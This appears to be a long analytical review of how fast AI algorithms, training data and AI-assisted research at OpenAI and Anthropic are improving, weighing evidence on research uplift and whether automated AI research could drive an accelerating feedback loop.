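In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used 231 models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

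The first experiments were ablations, which change one component of a model at a time and measure how much compute it then needs to reach the same pretraining loss. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and tested components such as the optimiser and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains imply that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Including published estimates for better datasets and other untested changes brings the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

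A second set of experiments explains most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and fitted this equation to the best results at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = k · C^(−α)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C is training compute, k is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. Ten times the compute therefore improves an LSTM only as much as 5.2 times the compute improves a Transformer, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 1.9-fold. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Undoing several improvements made to Transformers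 since 2017 hardly changed α, which suggests that these improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most extra compute for a larger network. With a hundred times the compute, their rule makes the network 29 times larger but uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, which here means about tenfold each. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but differ more in larger runs.

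Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute used for leading models in 2023, the Transformer improved efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, and everything else they included 2.6-fold. Together these make a gain of about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for more than 10 of those doublings. In a run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 level, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

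Over the 11 years, this is an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier and 1.3-fold at the small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give higher figures for the same study, 2.5 and 1.5. After five years, efficiency would be 98 times higher at 2.5-fold a year and less than 8 times higher at 1.5-fold.

The frontier estimate is uncertain because it extends results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. A 25 per cent change in the gap between the two values of α can lower the total from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the conclusion that scale matters is more reliable than any particular estimate of the total.

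Scale-dependence also makes it harder to tell progress in ideas from progress in scaling. Suppose a company uses the same modern methods every year and only enlarges its training runs. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the study to work out what would have happened if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that progress would still have come from the switch to Transformers. If progress is about half as fast without larger runs, the return to research, r, is also about half as high on a fixed amount of training compute. That would bring the computer-vision estimate of r below 1.

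### What happens when compute stops growing

The usual model of AI capability is C = A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. (C now stands for capability.) In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues replace it with an extreme version of scale-dependence:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better methods now help only while A is below T. Once A passes T, a company has methods it can't use because its training runs are too small. The table shows an invented company whose researchers double A every year, while T stays at 100 until the company doubles T in year 5.

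| Year | A | T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 320 | 100 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 640 | 200 | 128,000 | 40,000 |

In the extreme model, capability stalls at T², or 10,000. More AI researchers could still raise A, but this would no longer produce better AI researchers, which would break the feedback loop. When the company doubles its compute in year 5, capability quadruples because the larger run can use methods that researchers had already found. Someone who calculated efficiency as C/T would see it jump from 100 to 200 and might mistakenly credit that year's research.

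Progress at small scale was slower but did not stop, since Gundlach and colleagues still found a 20-fold gain there. Scale-dependence could even make a later intelligence explosion more likely. Forethought argues that if AI takes over research when training runs are far larger than today's, it may be able to use many methods that are useless now.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, which economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only if it stopped, and if compute had been scarce, they could not have tested large-scale methods anyway. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead learn to make better use of small runs, as many university laboratories do.

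The NanoGPT records give this reading some support because contestants made large gains on a fixed set of chips, though partly with borrowed techniques. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, is a larger-scale example. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed no better. This shows that a shortage of chips can encourage more efficient use of compute. It doesn't show that small-scale methods can replace large-scale ones, since V3 was still a very large model and its most important methods work best at scale. Compute has grown throughout the history of modern AI, so we can't tell from that history what researchers would have found without the growth.

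### What small runs can reveal

An idea that helps mainly at large scale may still be possible to find at small scale. Sanderson and colleagues separated past improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly with a lot of compute. They put the Transformer in the second group and estimated its gain at 20- to 50-fold, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. In their own tests on a small version of GPT-2, three improvements that help at every scale together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold.

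Josephson, who co-wrote the study, concluded that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, an AI workforce with few chips would struggle to find the next such advance.

But the study mainly measures the scale at which ideas are useful, which is different from the scale at which researchers found them. A reply to Josephson's post points out that the study's three main examples all came from papers whose training runs used about 10^19 operations, some ten million times less than a frontier run. These were the Transformer; mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each piece of text; and multi-query attention, which saves memory. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often find such ideas first in smaller experiments. Of the three, they tested only multi-query attention. It is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, but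 they measured its effect on training loss, so their test is little guide to its value.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of them if limited to either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they only carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

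For innovations that did need substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If both figures are right, the experiments behind these innovations have shrunk by almost 40 per cent a year relative to the largest runs. This supports Davidson's argument that researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the size of a full-scale run.

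Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in larger models. They also cover only published ideas that succeeded, so they would not include a good idea that researchers dropped because it looked useless in small runs.

Small runs can also help researchers predict how a large one will turn out. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. But such predictions can fail. The Kaplan rule pointed developers towards networks that were too large for their data, partly because it was based on small experiments. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A company could waste an expensive test on each of these ideas.

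Small runs were enough for Gundlach and colleagues to see that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Their own experiments used eight older chips and three days of final runs. They had to compare several sizes to see the advantage growing, because a single small run would have shown only a fixed advantage. However, they could not tell within a factor of ten how large the advantage would become, and they already knew which comparison to make. An AI workforce could use the same approach to choose ideas for larger tests, but it would still need chips for those tests and for the final run.

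Some ideas are not useful at small scale. Epoch AI notes that training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2. The record therefore suggests that limited compute would hold back an automated search more by making ideas harder to confirm and less valuable than by preventing the search from finding them.

### How much of the progress came from data

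Most estimates of algorithmic progress include all improvement that larger training runs don't explain, so they also count the effect of better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of this progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which uses nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions.

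Spending on data also suggests that it contributed to progress. In 2025, Millidge estimated the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at about $1 billion each. AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and they buy environments where models can practise, such as copies of popular websites. But high spending doesn't show how much of the progress came from data, and Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence. He proposed testing this directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

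Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes.

If the gains from better data and better recipes were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But they also report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. So the two seem to overlap a good deal in the compute they save, much like the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

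The results for data and for scale are more consistent than they first appear. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their figure for recipes leaves out the gain from adopting the Transformer, the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' study. Both teams find that later changes to the model helped only modestly in small runs.

Better data may matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one can learn from almost anything, and strict filtering may force it to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. In that case, researchers who used only small runs would choose the wrong data. Patel and Han also think that many changes to model recipes matter mainly because they keep very large training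 runs stable, an effect their experiment could not measure.

Ho and colleagues instead used an equation in which progress can let a model get more from each parameter or from each piece of training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the two gains multiply. For example, if text became twice as useful in a year and parameters 1.4 times as useful, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold.

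They found that most of the progress had the same effect as adding data. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck, in contrast to Millidge's argument. But the finding is compatible with that argument, because the equation represents both learning more from the same text and having better text as a larger dataset. A better way of learning still helps when the supply of good text runs out, while further gains from better text depend on finding or producing more of it. The split between data and parameters is also unreliable. According to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure could attribute most of the progress to parameters instead.

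### Whether AI can make the data it needs

If data drives much of the progress, AI systems can sustain that progress only by making better data than people already provide. Filtering can't keep improving the data indefinitely, because most of the datasets Patel and Han compared are selections from the same collection of web pages. Cunningham and colleagues also expect filtering to bring a one-time gain, but they think AI could help produce practice environments and other data for later stages of training.

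One established method is to use a large model to train a smaller one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The method reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but it depends on earlier scaling because someone has to train the larger model first.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes two problems for AI systems that improve on their own. First, once AI is better than the experts who now write demonstrations for it, it has to create better examples itself. Second, AI learned today's methods from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If it invents a replacement for the Transformer, no such material will exist for the new design, and its successors may understand that design less well than the Transformer.

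Forethought still expects the need for new data to slow an intelligence explosion rather than stop it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI can build exercises that teach a model more than any human demonstration could. AI can also produce better training examples by thinking for longer. And a company can use the same data in many experiments, so testing more ideas doesn't require more data.

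The main argument is that making data would be about equally difficult at every stage. Suppose three successive improvements would take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months without that work. If making data adds 50 per cent to each, they take 9, 8.1 and 7.3 months, and progress still accelerates. But if it adds 50 per cent to the first, 80 per cent to the second and 110 per cent to the third, they take 9, 9.7 and 10.2 months, and progress slows. Forethought gives no measurements that would show which case is more likely.

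Agents can already do at least some of this work. In the *RSIBench-Data* test, one improved a model's training data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could find many improvements like those in their study just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

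## How much better models raise research output inside AI companies

Better models strengthen the feedback loop only if AI companies get more research done with them. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise the output of the people who use them, so with an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one month what would otherwise take two. The most impressive figures are for the things that are easiest to count, such as how long agents run, how much code they write and how many experiments follow. Useful research results are much harder to count.

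### Agents, code and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff used coding agents up to mid-August. By then, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for less time in total than its people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference compute a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

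An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the total includes agents that other agents start, and many of them run at once. An hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious bug. So the figure shows how much OpenAI's researchers rely on agents, but not that research labour has increased fourfold.

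OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of help, so we can't infer from this figure how much time the agents saved.

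Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

A high share of code written by Claude is compatible with almost any increase in output. The share could reach 90 per cent with no increase at all if Claude merely typed what engineers would have typed anyway. The amount of code per engineer is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

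More code also means more to check, and Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. It now also has Claude review every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

The next step is running experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

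If each researcher runs twice as many experiments as last year but also has twice as many chips, the AI agents may have made no difference, or researchers may have needed them to use the extra chips. To find out which, OpenAI would have to compare researchers who have the same compute but different tools. Experiment size matters too, since a company can double the count by halving the size of each experiment.

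There is better evidence that agents have removed one bottleneck, researchers' reliance on colleagues for technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask for technical help.

### Choosing what to try

Faster coding and more experiments are worth less if people choose the wrong experiments. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research phase, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a very small share of their output.

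Anthropic tested this kind of judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

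These percentages overstate how well the models would do on research decisions in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If all research decisions fell into one of these two groups, Mythos Preview would match people overall only if people went wrong about two thirds of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still progress, since it was measured on the same set of moments. For now, the results suggest that a model is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher, and the researcher would still have to know when to take its advice.

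Agents can already carry out a whole project if people define it well. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a risk with any idea that researchers find in small runs.

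None of this amounts to full automation of AI research and development. METR (November 2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate this work. Owen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

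### Kwa's argument from eight times as much code

In a METR research note from July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to calculate uplift from Anthropic's code figures. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, writing eight times as much code implies an uplift above 2. It doesn't necessarily increase research eightfold, because researchers also read, think, plan and interpret results.

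The argument uses the same kind of production function as the debate over compute and labour, but the two inputs are now coding and everything else a researcher does. AI makes each hour of coding s times as productive and leaves the other work unchanged. The uplift U and the increase in code M are then:

U = [α · s^(σ−1) + (1−α)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ · U^(1−σ)

Here α is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa sets α at one half. When σ is 1, the equations reduce to M = s and U = M^α, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

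Nobody knows σ for this kind of work, but when M is 8, the uplift is nearly the same whether σ is low or high. If coding and other work are hard to substitute (low σ), extra code is worth little without more of the other work. Researchers would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If the two are easy to substitute (high σ), researchers shift their time towards coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

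The table shows this, and adds what the same equations would give in a hypothetical case with 50 times as much code.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Time spent on coding afterwards | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 50 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 | 13 |

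The estimate is stable only because 8 happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), where σ has little effect. With 50 times the code, the estimate would range from 3.7 to 13, so the calculation will become less informative if code output keeps rising.

The uplift also depends on how much of their time researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent a third rather than half, eight times the code gives an uplift of exactly 2 when σ is 1. If they spent a quarter, it gives about 1.7. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding, so the estimate is too low if AI also helps people plan experiments or analyse results.

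The most doubtful assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold and lowers the uplift to 2.1.

People also write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate dashboard for a minor result. The production function partly accounts for this, since extra code becomes less valuable as its quantity grows. But it assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance research. If they write extra code because it has become fun, or because colleagues can see it, the estimate is too high.

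Kwa judged that these problems would have to be very large to bring uplift below 2, and put the central estimate at about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains has very little value, researchers produce only about 2.7 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6.

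Rush's objection is persuasive because modest corrections would cross the threshold, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how large they are. Kwa's calculation is most useful for showing what Anthropic would have to measure. Comparing random samples of code from before and after the change, with redundant and unused code removed, would settle much of the dispute.

### What people report

Asking researchers directly avoids the need to interpret lines of code, but they have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. METR (May 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

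Both answers can be right, because AI changes which tasks people do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes uplift on old tasks (what people did before AI), on new tasks (everything they do with it) and in value. Suppose AI lets a researcher finish 40 hours of their usual work in 30 hours. They spend the other ten building tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand but are as valuable as 16 hours of their usual work. The uplift on old tasks is 1.33. The uplift on new tasks is 3, because the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI. The uplift in value is 1.4, because the week's work is worth 56 hours of what they used to do.

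Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic lists this among work that would not have happened otherwise, so it would be wrong to count the fixes as four years of engineering.

Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR is cautious about the size of these estimates because only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

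METR's staff reported the lowest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in METR's earlier trial. METR (February 2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that Claude Code reduced task time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 when seven of its technical staff used it. The author treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the true uplift was substantially lower, since people don't use the tool for everything and wouldn't have done some of the tasks without it.

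Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR's respondents. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should limit how much new low-value tasks inflated the estimates. Mythos Preview was also stronger than the models most of METR's respondents could use, so some of the difference may be real.

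Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. The March poll was larger, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents make in the same direction.

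### What experiments measure

In METR's first trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (February 2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent, but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

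That result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, and METR tried to update it with a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Another 47 developers took 4 per cent less time (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). AI probably made both groups faster, but both intervals include no effect.

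The second trial also had a problem that may affect all trials of this kind. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay, so the most enthusiastic users stayed out. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put people off. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

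METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants could not hold back tasks and did not have to work without AI. METR gave everyone the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

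This is the most direct evidence that a better model makes people more productive at a piece of AI research. It measures the gain from one model to the next, so the total gain over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. METR counted only the time people actively worked, so the speed-up is a saving in labour and doesn't measure compute use.

The task also suits AI unusually well, because the aim is fixed and a timer measures success. On a similar test at Anthropic, Mythos Preview made a small training script about 52 times as fast without human help, compared with about three times for Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world speed-up, since the result depends on how much room for improvement the original script leaves. A timer can't measure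 success at choosing a research direction, so the 1.8 figure probably overstates how much Fable 5 helps with research as a whole.

### How much of the uplift reaches research

Writing more code doesn't always produce more finished software. O'Reilly reports that the success rate of automated builds, which assemble and test new code, fell to 70.8 per cent, a five-year low, and that less of the code now reaches production. Failed builds may matter less in research, where a useful experiment may need only a few hundred lines that never go into a product. But Anthropic faces a similar limit, because its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

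Compute also limits the gain, because research depends on chips as well as labour. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of research might be roughly proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. On that formula, if every researcher gets 2.5 times as much done, research speeds up about 1.7-fold on the same chips. If the weight on labour is only 0.3, as the guess from Google DeepMind's Gemini researcher implied, the gain is about 1.3-fold.

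Anthropic's own estimate is higher. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in that version that the real figure might be above two, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

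With Greenblatt's weights, each researcher would need an uplift of about 3.4 to produce a factor of 1.97. That is closer to what Anthropic's staff reported in March than to Kwa's 2.5, although the models had improved by August. The staff may have been roughly right, or the company's estimate may rely on the same optimistic impressions. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing how Anthropic made its estimate.

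In August 2026, better models therefore most likely multiply research output at the leading companies by between 1.3 and 2, with compute held fixed. The lower end follows from Kwa's uplift of 2.5 with a weight of 0.3 on labour, and the upper end fits Anthropic's estimate. Even the upper end is far below the eightfold rise in code, because people still have to choose experiments, check results and wait for chips.

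## Whether progress at the frontier has sped up, and why

If AI tools have as much as doubled research output at the leading companies, those companies' models should be improving faster than before, unless ideas have become harder to find at the same rate. Few outsiders could check this until November 2026, when OpenAI published a series of internal measurements and METR reported on eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

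### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They give the pretraining loss of the company's base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51.

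Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at the date that best matches the data, February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

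The exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed during the slow years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. So the first part of the steep fall only brought OpenAI's regular models to a level that GPT-4.5 had already reached. Later models, up to GPT-6.2, went well beyond it.

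Part of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measured it. The sample of code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for this, newer models look worse than they are. That could make the early years look too flat, but it could not have caused the fall in 2026, two years after the change.

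Another criticism is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and other text for 19 models that anyone can download, and his results differed little among the three. He did not test the models in OpenAI's series, but his finding makes it less likely that the choice of code explains a change as large as sevenfold.

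### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A steady fall in loss would already be surprising if companies were only scaling up at a steady pace. The reason lies in the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small networks, which in a slightly more general form is:

L = E + k · C^(−α)

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and C is now effective compute. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss, L − E, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

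Suppose the avoidable loss starts at 0.5, α is 0.1 and effective compute grows tenfold every year. The loss then falls by 0.103 in the first year, 0.082 in the second and 0.065 in the third. To keep it falling by 0.103 a year, the company would have to increase effective compute 20-fold in the second year and 74-fold in the third.

By the same law, the loss falls each year by roughly α · (L − E) · g, where L − E is the avoidable loss and g is the growth rate of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The avoidable loss can only have shrunk, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, g must have risen at least sevenfold. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold, which a company might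 manage for a year or so by combining much larger training runs with better methods.

The ratio of seven therefore depends at least as much on how little OpenAI's base models improved before 2026 as on how fast they improve now, so an explanation of the ratio has to cover both periods.

### Three explanations for the break

One possibility is that AI systems have made OpenAI's researchers much better at finding improvements to pretraining. Another is that OpenAI used far more compute in its training runs. The last is that ideas people had developed over several years all reached finished models at about the same time.

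gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, combines the last two. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it is also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before. Once the company had solved its technical problems, it could apply the accumulated research and use chips that it had bought in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for one or more successively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat.

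The explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When the faster fall should begin | Loss at a given amount of training compute | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided research | When AI does a substantial share of the research | Falls faster than before | The loss keeps falling quickly as long as AI tools keep improving |
| Larger training runs | When the larger runs finish | Follows the old trend | The fall slows once compute returns to its usual growth |
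| Delayed human research | When the delayed ideas reach a finished model | Drops once, then follows the old trend | The fall slows once the backlog is used up |

The timing makes it doubtful that AI-aided research caused the break itself. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, and heavier use came later in the year. The models OpenAI released in February and March also depended on research and training from months earlier. AI help could still explain part of the drop since the summer.

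Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, which would have let the company do much larger pretraining runs by early 2026. That fits the compute explanation. But OpenAI has not published the compute used to train the 13 models, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. If larger runs were the whole explanation, the break would disappear from that plot.

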